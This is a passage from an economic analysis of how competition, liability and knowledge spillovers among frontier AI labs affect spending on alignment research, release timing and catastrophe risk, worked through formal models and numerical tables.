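| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the externality explains more than half of the gap on average. This results from how he sets the strength of the contest. He has no measurement of it, so he assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and works out how strong the contest must be to explain that choice. If a month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.3%, only a very strong contest can explain why labs refuse to wait. If it would lower the hazard by only 1.7%, the cost of waiting and the externality already account for 0.75%, so the contest has to account for less than 1%.

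If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, the externality and the losses from waiting would be enough in the model to push labs past the assumed pace, even without a contest. In the survey that Jones cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for existential risk. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they probably understate the risk at that speed. Still, someone who accepts estimates in that range has reason to doubt that the contest causes most of the danger.

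### The assumptions behind the disagreements

Polborn and Gan reach opposite conclusions about adding a third and fourth lab, even though they model the contest in much the same way. In both models, a small advantage raises a lab's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of labs. This factor is 0.25 for two labs and 0.19 for four, so the same small advantage raises a lab's chance of winning by a quarter less when there are four labs.

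The two models differ in what a lab risks by being reckless. In Polborn's model, a lab that goes beyond its rivals sets the danger for everyone and risks its owners' lives, however many labs there are. Adding labs therefore makes everyone safer, because it weakens the reward for recklessness. In Gan's main scenario, going from two labs to four cuts each lab's stake by 30% and halves the share of the hazard that each lab controls. The smaller stake slightly more than offsets the weaker reward. The loss of control accounts for nearly all of the rise in the contest part of the hurdle, from 4.5% to 9.6% a month.

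Armstrong and colleagues get the steepest increase in danger because they combine the two assumptions least favourable to safety. When labs know nothing about their capabilities, the reward for cutting corners doesn't weaken as rivals join, and a lab's safety matters only if it wins. Replacing the second assumption with a weakest-link assumption would make each lab responsible for the risk it created, whether it won or lost.

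Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues disagree with Gan about where a new lab gets its resources. If it hires researchers and buys chips that existing labs would have used, the industry's total resources don't grow, and the fixed pool is the better description. If new investors pay for more data centres and for training more researchers, each existing lab can keep what it had, as in Gan's model. Chip supply is hard to expand within months but much easier to expand over several years, so the fixed pool probably describes a new lab's immediate effect better than its lasting one.

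The risk from additional labs also depends on whether their systems fail for the same reason. The weakest-link model has one unknown threshold for the whole industry. If every lab uses a training method that produces dangerous goals above some level of capability, the first lab to reach that level discovers the problem for everyone, and four cautious labs behind it add little risk. But if each lab can also make its own mistakes, such as leaving a flaw in the software that contains a model during testing, every lab adds a separate hazard. Five labs with a 1% hazard each would have a total risk of 1% if they could fail only for the same reason and at the same point, and 4.9% if their failures were unrelated. The actual risk is probably between those figures, because labs that use similar methods share many weaknesses, but each also writes its own software and employs its own staff.

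## How more developers change the knowledge spillover

A new lab adds a system that could cause a catastrophe, but it can also add to what the other labs know. If it does alignment research and some of its findings leak, the existing labs become safer without having to do that research themselves. The new lab learns from them too. Each lab then needs less research of its own to reach a given level of safety, and more of the benefit of its research goes to rivals.

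As the number of labs rises, each lab can therefore do less research while the industry as a whole does more. The knowledge each lab can use may rise or fall, and so may the total hazard. A fall in one lab's research budget is therefore little evidence of how the industry's total research, the knowledge each lab can use, or the total hazard has changed.

### One, three and five labs

The next table repeats the three-lab calculation for one lab and for five. The other inputs stay the same, including the spillover rate of one half and each lab's $1 trillion stake, so the results differ only because the spillover and the number of systems that could fail change.

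| | One lab | Three labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research per lab | $23 billion | $12 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Research by the industry | $23 billion | $36 billion | $41 billion |
| Knowledge each lab can use | 2.3 units | 2.4 units | 2.5 units |
| Hazard at each lab | 1.0% | 0.91% | 0.83% |
| Total hazard | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Private share | 1.0% | 0.55% | 0.40% |
| Best research per lab for society | $69 billion | $38 billion | $27 billion |
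| Best total hazard for society | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.017% |

Each of the five labs spends almost two thirds less than the single lab but knows slightly more, because it also benefits from half of the $33 billion that the other four spend. Each lab's system is slightly safer, but the total hazard still quadruples because there are five systems instead of one.

Spending per lab falls as the number of labs rises from one to five, but this is not in itself underinvestment, because the best amount for society falls almost as steeply, from $69 billion to $27 billion per lab. Labs that learn from one another don't each have to pay for everything they know. A single lab does 33% of the best amount of alignment research, and each of five labs does 31%. You couldn't see this shortfall by looking only at one lab's budget, which falls sharply, or only at the industry's total, which nearly doubles.

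The spillover does make the remaining gap more dangerous. If labs valued their rivals' safety like their own, the total hazard would be 1.5% with three labs and 1.7% with five. Because they don't, the hazard is 1.8 times as high with three labs and 2.5 times as high with five. As the number of labs grew very large, this multiple would approach 10 but never exceed it, because almost all the private benefit of research would then come from the shared loss, which is a tenth of what a lab can lose.

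### Weaker incentives and cheaper knowledge

Although the spillover lowers the private share, secrecy would not make these labs safer. The next table shows five labs with different spillover rates.

| Spillover rate | Research per lab | Research by the industry | Total hazard | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $23 billion | $115 billion | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | $12 billion | $60 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
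| 0.5 | $8.3 billion | $41 billion | 4.2% | 0.40% |
| 1 | $5.3 billion | $26 billion | 3.6% | 0.28% |

The private share is lowest in the last row, where the labs are safest. When everything leaks, the five labs together spend less than a quarter of what they would if nothing leaked, but each can use all of the research. Their hazard is also lower, because a lab that makes its rivals safer reduces its own exposure to the shared loss. If the whole $1 trillion were an own-cause loss instead, with no shared loss, each lab would stop at a hazard of 1% whatever the spillover rate, so leaks would save the labs money without making anyone safer.

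The economist Michael Spence described this trade-off for industrial research in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984). In his model, a firm's research lowers its own production costs, and a fraction of it lowers its rivals' costs as well. The leak weakens each firm's incentive to do research, but it also makes progress cheaper for the industry. If each of N firms is to have k units of usable knowledge, the industry has to pay for

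N × k / [1 + θ(N − 1)]

units of research. Five firms that share nothing need 5k. If the spillover rate is one half they need 1.67k, and if everything leaks they need only k. With a rate of one half, the industry never has to pay for more than 2k, however many firms join. Spence concluded that large spillovers can go with very good results if a subsidy makes up for the weak incentives.

The labs in the table lose no customers when rivals use their findings. Suppose instead that, at a spillover rate of one half, better-informed rivals took $2 billion in sales from a lab for every $10 billion it spent on research. The total hazard with five labs would rise from 4.2% to 5%, the same as with no spillover. With larger losses, the total hazard would be lower if the labs kept their findings secret.

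### When two cooperating firms do more research

Economists have studied the competition for customers most closely in models where firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. The best-known model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In it, two firms sell the same product. Research that takes $1 off one firm's cost per unit also takes θ dollars off its rival's, and each further dollar of savings is harder to achieve than the last.

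One firm's research has two opposite effects on the other. It gives the researching firm a cost advantage, so that firm produces more and drives down the price. But it also lowers the rival's costs. In the equations, the rival's output changes in proportion to

2θ − 1

so research harms the rival if the spillover rate is below one half and helps it if the rate is above one half.

A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores this effect. Two firms that set their budgets together to maximise their combined profits take it into account, even if they still compete for customers. They therefore do less research than independent firms when the spillover rate is below one half, and more when it is above.

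The next table applies their formulas to an example. The highest price anyone would pay is $100 above the initial cost per unit, and the slope of the demand curve multiplied by the steepness of research costs is 4. The figures show how much each firm's research lowers its own cost per unit.

| Spillover rate | Firms compete throughout | Firms cooperate only on research | Firms cooperate on research and sales | Best for society |
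|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $11.4 | $7.2 | $8.2 | $18.3 |
| 0.8 | $7.6 | $12.2 | $14.1 | $37.8 |

At the higher rate, firms that cooperate on everything come closest to the best amount of research, because they can keep more of what it earns. They also restrict output to raise prices, so customers get less of the product than if the firms cooperated only on research. At the lower rate, competing firms come closest to the best amount. The original paper had this ranking wrong because of a reversed inequality, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum.

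In the two economists' model, cooperation increased spending whenever spillovers were large, because firms that shared the gains had more reason to invest. The economists had expected cooperation to reduce spending by eliminating duplicated work.

### More than two firms

Suzumura (1992), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, extended the analysis to any number of firms and many shapes of demand curve. His collected papers, *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), also contain the full argument. He calls spillovers "sufficiently large" if one firm's research leads its rivals to produce more. When spillovers are that large, both competing and cooperating firms do too little research, although cooperating firms generally want to do more than competing ones.

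If demand is linear, whether cooperation raises research in his equations depends on whether the spillover rate is above or below one half, however many firms there are. Adding firms does change how the amount of research competing firms do compares with the best amount.

The difference is clearest when no knowledge spills over between firms. With the same numbers as in the last table, two competing firms would each cut their cost per unit by $12.5, which is less than the best amount of $14.3. Five firms would each cut it by $7.5, which is 40% less but still more than the best amount, which falls to $5.3. So two firms would each do too little research, and five would each do too much. Each firm invests partly to win customers from the others, which adds less to the industry's output than to the firm's own sales, and each pays separately for savings that the others could have used.

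These comparisons assume that society could also make the firms charge no more than their costs. Suzumura doubts that any democratic government could do this, so he repeats the analysis for a government that can influence research but must leave prices and output to the firms. The results for large spillovers still hold. Without spillovers, competing firms still do too much research if there are enough of them, and two or three firms are enough in many of the cases he considers.

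Whether firms can do too much research depends on how they compete. In Suzumura's model they choose quantities, so a firm that lowers its costs produces more and its rivals cut back. *Cooperative and Non-Cooperative R&D in Oligopoly* (Suzumura and Yanagawa, 1991) considers firms that sell somewhat different products and choose prices. These firms do too little research, however many there are and however much knowledge leaks. A firm with lower costs can charge less, but its rivals then cut their own prices, which takes away part of the gain. AI labs resemble both kinds of firm, because they set prices but the computing power they have already secured limits how much they can sell.

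Both models fit alignment research that improves a product. Research on rare catastrophes wins few customers, so developers lack the main reason to do too much of it. Harm to the public, which neither model includes, is another reason to expect too little of this research.

### Fixed costs and smaller labs

In the example with one, three and five labs, a lab can buy any amount of research, and its stake stays the same no matter how many rivals it has. If new rivals shrink that stake, the fixed-cost problem Trout describes gets worse.

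Suppose an exploratory programme costs $4 billion and would lower a lab's hazard by 0.2 percentage points. A single lab with $3 trillion to lose would gain $6 billion, so it would fund the programme. If three labs divided the industry equally, each would have $1 trillion to lose and would gain only $2 billion, so none would fund the programme alone. Keeping the result secret would not change this, because a lab gains only $2 billion from its own use of the result. If all three could use the result and split the cost, each would pay about $1.3 billion, and they would fund it.

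A smaller stake also reduces research that labs can do bit by bit, though less abruptly. If the labs' combined stake stayed at $3 trillion however many labs there were, with nine tenths of it still own-cause loss, one lab would spend $34 billion, three would spend $36 billion between them and five would spend $33 billion. Total spending would hardly change, but the total hazard would rise from 0.33% with one lab to 2.7% with three and 6.9% with five.

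So the rise in industry spending in the first table depends on new labs adding to the total money that labs could lose. They may do this when a wealthy company enters from another business, or when the market is growing fast. If newcomers mostly take customers from existing labs, the industry would have more systems to make safe but about the same amount of research to draw on.

### Duplicated work and different approaches

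The model also assumes that no two labs make the same discovery. In the model, half of a rival's research is useful to a lab, and all of that half is new to it. In practice, labs that build similar systems run into similar problems, and a lab gains nothing from a leaked finding it has already made itself.

If half of what leaked to each lab was already known there, a spillover rate of one half would have the same effect as a rate of one quarter. With five labs, each would spend $12 billion, instead of the $8.3 billion it would spend if no work overlapped. The industry would spend nearly $19 billion more in total, yet the total hazard would be 4.5% instead of 4.2%. The higher spending would be a sign of wasted work, and lower spending can likewise be a sign that labs are sharing what they learn.

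Secrecy makes duplication worse, especially when an idea fails. A lab that publishes its successes but not its failures leaves its rivals to repeat the failures. If ruling out an approach cost $1 billion, five labs that each did it alone would spend $5 billion to learn the same thing.

More labs can also mean more ideas. Trout lists several young fields that might each produce a breakthrough. Researchers in AI control look for ways to get useful work from a model that may be untrustworthy, while those in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a model. Progress in one does not make the other redundant. Suppose five approaches each have an independent 20% chance of solving an alignment problem. If five labs each try a different one, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all try the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance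 is 20% at the same cost.

Five labs may not try five different approaches, because they hire from the same universities and read the same papers, and a lab that fears falling behind may copy the leader's methods. A single large lab could also fund all five approaches, although its managers might be quicker to drop the ones they found unpromising. The case for more labs on these grounds is strongest if the new labs bring researchers with different ideas and the existing labs can learn what they find.

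Cooperation could reduce the overlap in research. Suzumura suggests that some members of a group of firms might do all the research while every member shares the cost, which would save both equipment and effort. But fewer teams would then be in a position to notice a mistake.

### A spillover rate that depends on the number of labs

So far we have assumed that the spillover rate stays the same as more labs join. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin argue that economists should explain the rate instead of assuming it, and they name three things that influence it. General research leaks more than work on a specific application. Findings leak more easily between makers of standardised products, because each firm can apply them to its own product. Firms that have agreed to cooperate learn more from one another than outsiders do, and the rate would be 1 if they fully integrated their laboratories.

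More labs could raise or lower the spillover rate. Researchers would have more places to move to, and they take knowledge with them when they move. But each lab would also have more rivals to worry about. Arora and colleagues found that companies publish less when rivals use their science, which suggests that labs might respond by keeping more secrets.

If the spillover rate fell from one half to one quarter as the industry grew from three labs to five, each lab would still spend $12 billion on research and would still have a hazard of 0.91% and a private share of 0.55%. An existing lab could not tell from its own figures that the industry had changed, but the total hazard would rise from 2.7% to 4.5%. If the rate rose to 1 instead, each lab would cut its research to $5.3 billion and the total hazard would be 3.6%. That is still higher than with three labs, because better sharing only partly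 makes up for the two extra systems.

Firms can also choose the spillover rate. *Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates* (Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders, 2003) models two cooperating firms that decide how much knowledge to pass to each other as well as how much research to do. Frontier labs have a similar choice when they decide what to share through an industry body and what to withhold from labs outside it.

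Some new labs may use other labs' knowledge without adding any. Suppose two newcomers join the three-lab industry, use half of what the original labs learn and do no alignment research themselves, perhaps because they cannot hire the researchers. Each newcomer would have a hazard of about 1.5%, nearly twice that of each original lab, and the total hazard would be 5.3%, compared with 4.2% if all five labs did research. The original labs would raise their spending slightly, from $12 billion to $12.8 billion each, because a disaster at a newcomer would hurt them too.

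Using a 1994 survey of American manufacturers, the economist Marco Ceccagnoli also found that imitators don't necessarily discourage investment in research. Firms did more research to cut costs when a larger share of their rivals only copied, and imitation by the rivals that did innovate then discouraged that research less. These firms were trying to lower their costs, not to avoid a shared disaster, but the result is still a reason not to judge the spillover by the number of labs alone.

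### Evidence from pollution control

No industry offers a direct test of how the number of firms affects research to prevent catastrophes, but pollution control is the nearest comparison. According to Trout, Farber and Martin (1986) found in *Market Structure and Pollution Control under Imperfect Surveillance* that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in measures such as treating wastewater and recycling toxic chemicals, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

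Simon and Prince (2016), in *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases*, found nearly the opposite. They used five years of data on thousands of American facilities in hundreds of industries, and measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. Three equal firms score 33% and five equal firms score 20%. When the index fell by one percentage point, a facility's toxic releases fell by nearly 2% on average.

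The two studies measure different things. A plant can release less because it treats its waste better or because it produces less, and Simon and Prince found signs of both. Only better treatment contradicts Farber and Martin. It is also the only effect that carries over to AI, because a model could cause a catastrophe even if its lab had few customers.

The finding is also about individual facilities. Taken literally, it implies that a fall in the index from 33% to 20% would cut each facility's releases by a little under a quarter. If the number of facilities also rose by two thirds, total releases would still rise by about a quarter. Simon and Prince found no evidence that competition raised total pollution, but an industry can become more competitive without building more factories, whereas a new frontier lab always adds a system.

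A later study, *Does Competition Prevent Industrial Pollution?* (2019), may explain some of the conflict. It found that pollution rises with market concentration up to a certain level and falls beyond it, so new competitors would reduce pollution in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with very few. If this pattern applies to frontier AI at all, more competition would probably do harm, because the industry has very few firms.

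Competition can also make an industry cleaner by accident. Grinstein and Larkin (2020) studied American electricity companies after regulators opened their markets to competition. The companies switched to cheaper fossil fuels, which happened to pollute less, and ran plants inefficiently at peak capacity less often. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between industries, because the change came from new rules and not from the companies' own decisions about pollution. But pressure to cut costs will make an AI lab safer in this way only if the safer method is also cheaper. That may be true of some work on reliability, but longer testing before release takes more time and money.

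## Where the two failures push together and where they oppose each other

The catastrophe externality and the knowledge spillover both reduce what a lab spends on alignment research. But they can work against each other when a lab decides whether to publish its findings, when to release a model and how fast to develop the next one. Correcting one failure may then make the lab less willing to do something else that society wants.

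### Research spending

Suppose one of three labs could carry out a project that would lower each lab's probability of causing a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would cost the world $2 trillion, so the project is worth $6 billion to society. The lab would pay for half of the damage its own system caused and would lose nothing if a rival caused a catastrophe. The project is therefore worth only $1 billion to the lab, which would turn it down if it cost $4 billion.

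The project would be worth $2 billion to this lab if every lab had to pay for all the damage it caused, and $3 billion if liability stayed the same but the two rivals paid for the benefit they received. Neither change alone would get the project funded. Both together would raise its value to $6 billion, because a rival that expects to pay for more damage will also pay more for a finding that prevents it.

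Jaffe and colleagues describe another cause of low spending, separate from both failures. The developer of a technology can judge its prospects better than outside investors can, so investors doubt the promised returns and demand a premium. A lab that had to raise money for a long and uncertain alignment programme would face the same problem, even if it kept all its findings and paid for all its accidents.

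### Publishing findings

In the three-lab example, half of what each lab learns leaks to its rivals whatever the lab does, and the lab can choose whether to publish the rest. Publishing it would help protect the lab from the $100 billion it would lose if a rival caused a catastrophe, but the lab might also lose customers.

Each rival has a hazard of 0.91%. A little extra knowledge lowers that hazard at a rate of 0.91 percentage points per unit, so the benefit to the lab that gives it away is

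$100 billion × 0.91% = about $0.9 billion per unit

A whole unit is worth less, about $0.6 billion, because each successive part removes less hazard. The lab keeps the finding secret if publishing would cost it more than this in lost sales. At the same rate, making the rival safer is worth $909 billion per unit to society.

Suppose each lab has to pay for all $100 trillion of the damage it causes, and still loses $100 billion if a rival causes a catastrophe. The labs do much more research, and the hazard at each falls to 0.01%. Each unit of knowledge given to a rival is then worth only about $10 million to the giver, because the rival is already careful. Even a small loss of sales would outweigh that. Correcting the externality therefore raises research spending but weakens the incentive to publish. Secrecy also does less harm, because each unit of knowledge is now worth only $10 billion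 to society.

The incentive to publish depends mostly on how much of a lab's loss is shared.

| What a lab can lose | Hazard at each lab | Value to the giver, per unit | Value to society, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, all own-cause | 1% | Nothing | $1 trillion |
| $900 billion own-cause, $100 billion shared | 0.91% | $0.9 billion | $909 billion |
| $1 trillion, all shared | 0.5% | $5 billion | $500 billion |
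| $99.9 trillion own-cause, $100 billion shared | 0.01% | $10 million | $10 billion |

A lab has a strong safety reason to help its rivals if it mainly fears extinction or a government ban on the whole industry, but no such reason if it mainly fears lawsuits.

These figures assume that rivals do not cut back their own research. If a rival does one unit less for each unit it receives, its hazard does not fall and the giver gains nothing. In the example, a rival would want to cut back at least that much, because it already had all the knowledge it was willing to pay for. The giver could be worse off, since half of the research that the rival dropped would have leaked back to the giver.

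Publishing is more useful when the recipient has no alignment research of its own to cut in response. The two newcomers in the earlier five-lab example did no alignment research and had a hazard of about 1.5% each. Giving knowledge to one of them would be worth about $1.5 billion per unit to a lab with $100 billion of shared loss. For the same reason, publishing is more useful when a rival could not have made the finding itself.

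### Release timing

A lab can learn whether a model is safe by testing it, by releasing it, or by waiting to see what happens when a rival releases something similar. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice with two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology may be unsafe. If a firm releases its technology in the first period, everyone soon learns whether it is safe, because an unsafe technology causes a catastrophe and the firm then withdraws it. If the firm waits, it tests the technology privately and decides in the second period whether to release it. The tests never flag a safe technology as unsafe, but they miss some unsafe ones. The two technologies may also share flaws, since AI companies build on similar foundations.

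With only one firm, private and social incentives agree when

D / l = 1 + C

Here D is the social loss from a catastrophe, l is what the firm loses, and C is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of the firm's profit. So the firm should bear the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If consumers gain $3 for each dollar of profit, the firm gets a quarter of the benefit and should bear a quarter of the harm. If it bore all of the harm, it would wait too long to release. A lab that would lose $1 trillion in a $100 trillion catastrophe bears 1% of the harm, so its incentives would be right only if consumers gained $99 for every dollar it earned.

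Competition adds two opposing distortions. The first is premature release. Suppose a firm with the market to itself would earn $10 billion per period from a safe technology and lose $100 billion from an unsafe one, and each technology has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Releasing a technology untested would lose $1 billion on average in the first period. If tests are perfect, the two firms would earn the most in total by waiting.

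But a firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows. This advantage matters only if both technologies turn out to be safe. The probability of that is about 86% if the correlation between their risks is one half.

| Market share the first firm keeps | Average gain from being first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.4 billion | Both wait |
| 60% | $0.9 billion | Both wait or both release |
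| 70% | $1.7 billion | Both release |

In the last row, the head start is worth more than the $1 billion loss, so each firm releases whatever the other does. In the middle row, a firm would not release alone. But if its rival releases, releasing too splits the market, which costs the firm only $0.5 billion on average and avoids a lasting disadvantage. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms would earn more if both waited, but neither wants to wait alone.

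The second distortion is that each firm waits for the other to release first. Suppose the two technologies have the same flaws, the tests catch 75% of unsafe ones, the probability of being unsafe is 14%, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. If one firm releases, it loses $0.24 billion on average over the two periods. The other learns for free whether its own technology is safe, and earns $3.4 billion. If both wait, each earns $1.2 billion. So each waits, although their combined profit would be higher if one released first ($3.2 billion) than if both waited ($2.5 billion).

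This is a knowledge spillover. The firm that releases first bears the burden of finding out whether the technology is safe, and its rival uses the answer. In research, such a spillover leaves labs knowing too little about safety, but in release decisions it makes them more cautious, which counteracts both the externality and the advantage of being first.

The distortion that can arise depends on how risky the technology is. The next table gives Choi and colleagues' results for a firm that keeps 75% of the market by being first and loses one period's profit in a catastrophe.

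| Probability of being unsafe | Effect of competition |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | None, because the firms release at once whether they compete or cooperate |
| 50% to 60% | Firms may release too early |
| 60% to 73% | Firms may wait when one or both should release |
| Above 73% | None, because nobody releases in the first period |

The probabilities are so high because the firm has little to lose. In the two examples above, it loses ten times as much, and the same distortions appear at 10% and 14%. Within the middle two ranges, the outcome also depends on how accurate the tests are and how similar the technologies are. Similar technologies make a race more likely at the lower risks, because both firms will probably succeed and have to compete later. At the higher risks, they generally make waiting more likely, because a rival's release reveals more.

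In the table, "too early" and "too late" are judged by the firms' combined profits, not the public interest. If the social loss is large enough and the two periods count equally, society is best off when neither firm releases in the first period. In that case, waiting for a rival protects the public, even though it costs the firms money.

The model fits accidents that a company can stop by withdrawing its product. It fits an open-weight release less well, because nobody can recall the copies, and it does not fit extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. It also leaves out shared losses, so one firm's catastrophe causes its rival no loss and may even leave the rival with the whole market. The firms in the model cannot spend money to make their technology safer, and Choi and colleagues name adding that option as an important extension.

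### Better safety research and the speed of development

In Gan's model of three racing labs, better safety research makes the labs develop faster, which offsets part of the benefit. The following table includes the earlier example of a 25% improvement in productivity.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the main scenario | Risk if labs kept their original speed | Computing power that labs put into capability research | Risk at the speed they choose |
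|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| The same | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research improves, the labs' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the resulting reduction in risk. More productive research removes a larger fraction of the remaining danger each month, but it also leaves less danger to remove. In the lower rows the second effect is larger, so a month of delay removes less danger and the labs delay less.

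Some of this extra speed would make sense even without a market failure. Under a common rule for all the labs, a 25% improvement would raise capability research from 0.06% to 0.22% of computing power, and the risk would still fall from 5.8% to 4.9%.

The first row points to one way the two failures can compound each other. When safety research is less productive, labs race harder because they learn less by waiting. Gan notes that productivity and effort both affect the rate at which safety knowledge grows. So if spillovers lead labs to do less safety research, they may also lead labs to develop faster, which adds to the effect of the externality. Gan does not model how much safety research labs choose to do.

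An earlier model by Robert Trager and colleagues allows for a larger offset. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model, describes a breakthrough that every company learns about and that makes AI systems safer at every level of performance. Companies then accept riskier designs to outperform their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. The benefit survives if companies are already so close to the limit of what they can build that increasing performance further is impractical. A small safety improvement may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at that limit. The labs in Gan's model reach a similar limit in the last row of the table, where they have no more computing power to move into capability research.

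### When faster safety progress favours restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches the opposite conclusion about how firms respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a constant speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the most advanced technology is not ahead of safety. Once it gets ahead, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time.

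Suppose a year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profit by α = 20% and lowers its rival's by β = 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of top speed, and that the hazard is 3% a year whenever the technology is ahead of safety. Both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they both race, and by 5% if they both stay level with safety. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth for a 3% annual risk, so both firms race.

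If safety advances at 80% of top speed, staying level with it gives growth of 8% a year. Racing then adds only 2 points, which is not worth the risk. The general comparison is between the hazard and

(1 − g)(α − β)

Even so, a leader may not want to slow down alone. If its rival races no matter what, the leader gives up growth of

(1 − g)α

which is 4% a year in this case. Both racing and restraint can therefore last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

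| Speed of safety, as a share of top speed | Growth that both firms gain by racing | Growth that a leader loses by slowing alone | What can last when the hazard is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | Racing |
| 80% | 2% | 4% | Racing or restraint |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | Restraint |

In this example the hazard jumps to 3% as soon as the technology gets ahead of safety. The earlier result, that firms may race even when safety is almost as fast as they are, applies to a hazard that rises gradually from zero. Racing firms then get ahead of safety only slowly, so the hazard also rises slowly.

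The two models disagree mainly because only Fudenberg and Koh's includes a safe speed. Faster safety progress raises that speed, so firms can earn more without taking any risk and have less to gain by racing. In Gan's model every speed carries some risk, and better safety research reduces what a lab can achieve by slowing down further. The labs in his model also choose one level of capability research for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, so if the leader slows down, its rival may slow down too.

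Both models imply that better safety research lets companies move faster. Even the restrained firms in the table develop faster as safety improves, reaching 90% of top speed in the last row. The models differ on whether companies then stay within what is safe, which depends partly on whether anyone can measure that limit. Labs would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms if they could reliably tell when a model was too capable for their safety methods, and closer to Gan's if they could only guess how much danger another month of work would remove.

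Restraint also depends on labs seeing what their rivals are doing. In a version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in which firms release new models only after a delay, a firm can race in secret until its first faster model comes out. If the delay is six months and safety advances at 80% of top speed, the firm can build a lead worth about five weeks of development at top speed. A long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain when the hazard is in the intermediate range, but firms can sustain it under any delay if the hazard is high enough.

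### Sharing capability findings

Findings about how to make models more capable leak, as safety findings do, and the leaks discourage capabilities research in the same way. If labs are developing AI too fast, slowing that research could be helpful.

Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. The labs then share a single frontier, so none can get ahead. This removes both the contest and the hazard externality, which is the harm that one lab's speed does to the others. With separate frontiers, each of N labs counts only 1/N of the hazard it adds but gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier. With a shared frontier, the same research brings everyone's arrival forward by only 1/N as much. The lab's gain shrinks in the same proportion as the hazard it counts, so it chooses the pace that is best for all the labs together.

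In the main scenario, this would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%, the same as under a common rule. The labs would still ignore losses to the public, so most of the catastrophe externality would remain.

Gan lists three reasons why real publication would achieve less than it does in the model. A lab that published after a delay would have a head start, so part of the contest would return. A lab could also get ahead by keeping some of its research private. Finally, foreign rivals could use the findings, a possibility the model leaves out. He adds that publication would have to be enforced. In the model, labs also contribute to the shared frontier at no direct cost, and nobody uses the published findings to do harm. The result therefore explains why secrecy speeds up a race better than it predicts what would happen if labs published everything.

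### A test for telling the failures apart

An alignment method makes AI safer only if someone develops it and labs use it. Jaffe and colleagues distinguish the same two steps in clean technology, calling them innovation and adoption. If labs know about a method but don't use it, that suggests the catastrophe externality is the cause. The knowledge spillover is probably the cause when no lab develops a useful method, or when one lab develops it and never shares it.

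Suppose one lab in the three-lab example could use a published monitoring method that would lower its own hazard by 0.1 percentage points. The method would be worth $100 billion to society but only $1 billion to the lab, which can lose $1 trillion. If the method cost $2 billion to run, the lab would not use it, but it would if it had to pay for all the damage it caused. The spillover rate does not affect this decision.

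It is harder to tell why a method was never developed, because the externality discourages invention too. One test is whether the labs would fund the work if they split the cost. In the example of the project that would make three labs safer, each lab would gain $1 billion. If the project cost $2.5 billion, no lab would fund it alone but all three would fund it together, so the spillover is the obstacle. If it cost $4 billion, they would reject it even together, because they would bear only half of the damage it prevented. Trout's suspicion that labs neglect exploratory research fits the first case if the labs' combined gain would cover the cost.

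If a lab develops a method but keeps it secret because it expects rivals to use it to take its customers, that is clearer evidence of the spillover. But a lab might also keep a method secret for fear of breaking antitrust law or helping criminals.

Methods can also go unused for other reasons. Jaffe and colleagues note that new technology usually spreads slowly because people learn whether it works by watching others use it. Rivals would learn from the first lab to try a new safeguard on its most capable model without compensating it, so each lab might wait for another to go first. This spillover cannot explain why a lab neglects a safeguard that others have used successfully for years. Poor information can also hold back methods that would pay for themselves. For example, builders leave out energy-saving equipment if buyers cannot tell how much money it would save them.

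The contest between labs is the hardest cause to rule out. It could explain the reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, for example. If a lab refused to use an established safeguard that cost money but did not slow its work, that would be much stronger evidence of the externality.

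## Which remedy corrects which failure

Different remedies change different terms in the equation for a lab's private share of the benefit from its research:

ρ = (1/D) × [m + l / (1 + θ(N − 1))]

A liability rule changes the lab's losses, l and m. An agreement to share findings raises the spillover rate, θ, and a merger lowers the number of labs, N. A research subsidy does not change the private share, but it makes research cheaper, so the lab does more of it. The equation does not include the contest, which needs other remedies, such as limits on speed.

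### Liability for one lab or for all of them

Under the usual rule, whoever causes harm pays for it. If a lab pays for all the damage its own system causes and has no other loss, its private share is

ρ = 1 / (1 + θ(N − 1))

When each rival can use half of the lab's findings, this comes to 50% with three labs and 33% with five. A law could instead split the bill equally among all the labs, whichever one caused the catastrophe. Every loss would then be a shared loss, and the private share would be

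ρ = 1/N

or 33% with three labs and 20% with five. The equal split gives labs less reason to do research unless their findings leak completely, in which case the two rules are equally good.

But labs also take actions other than research. The next table shows how much of the benefit of an action goes to the lab that takes it when there are three labs.

| What the lab does | Each lab pays for its own catastrophes | All three split every bill |
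|---|---|---|
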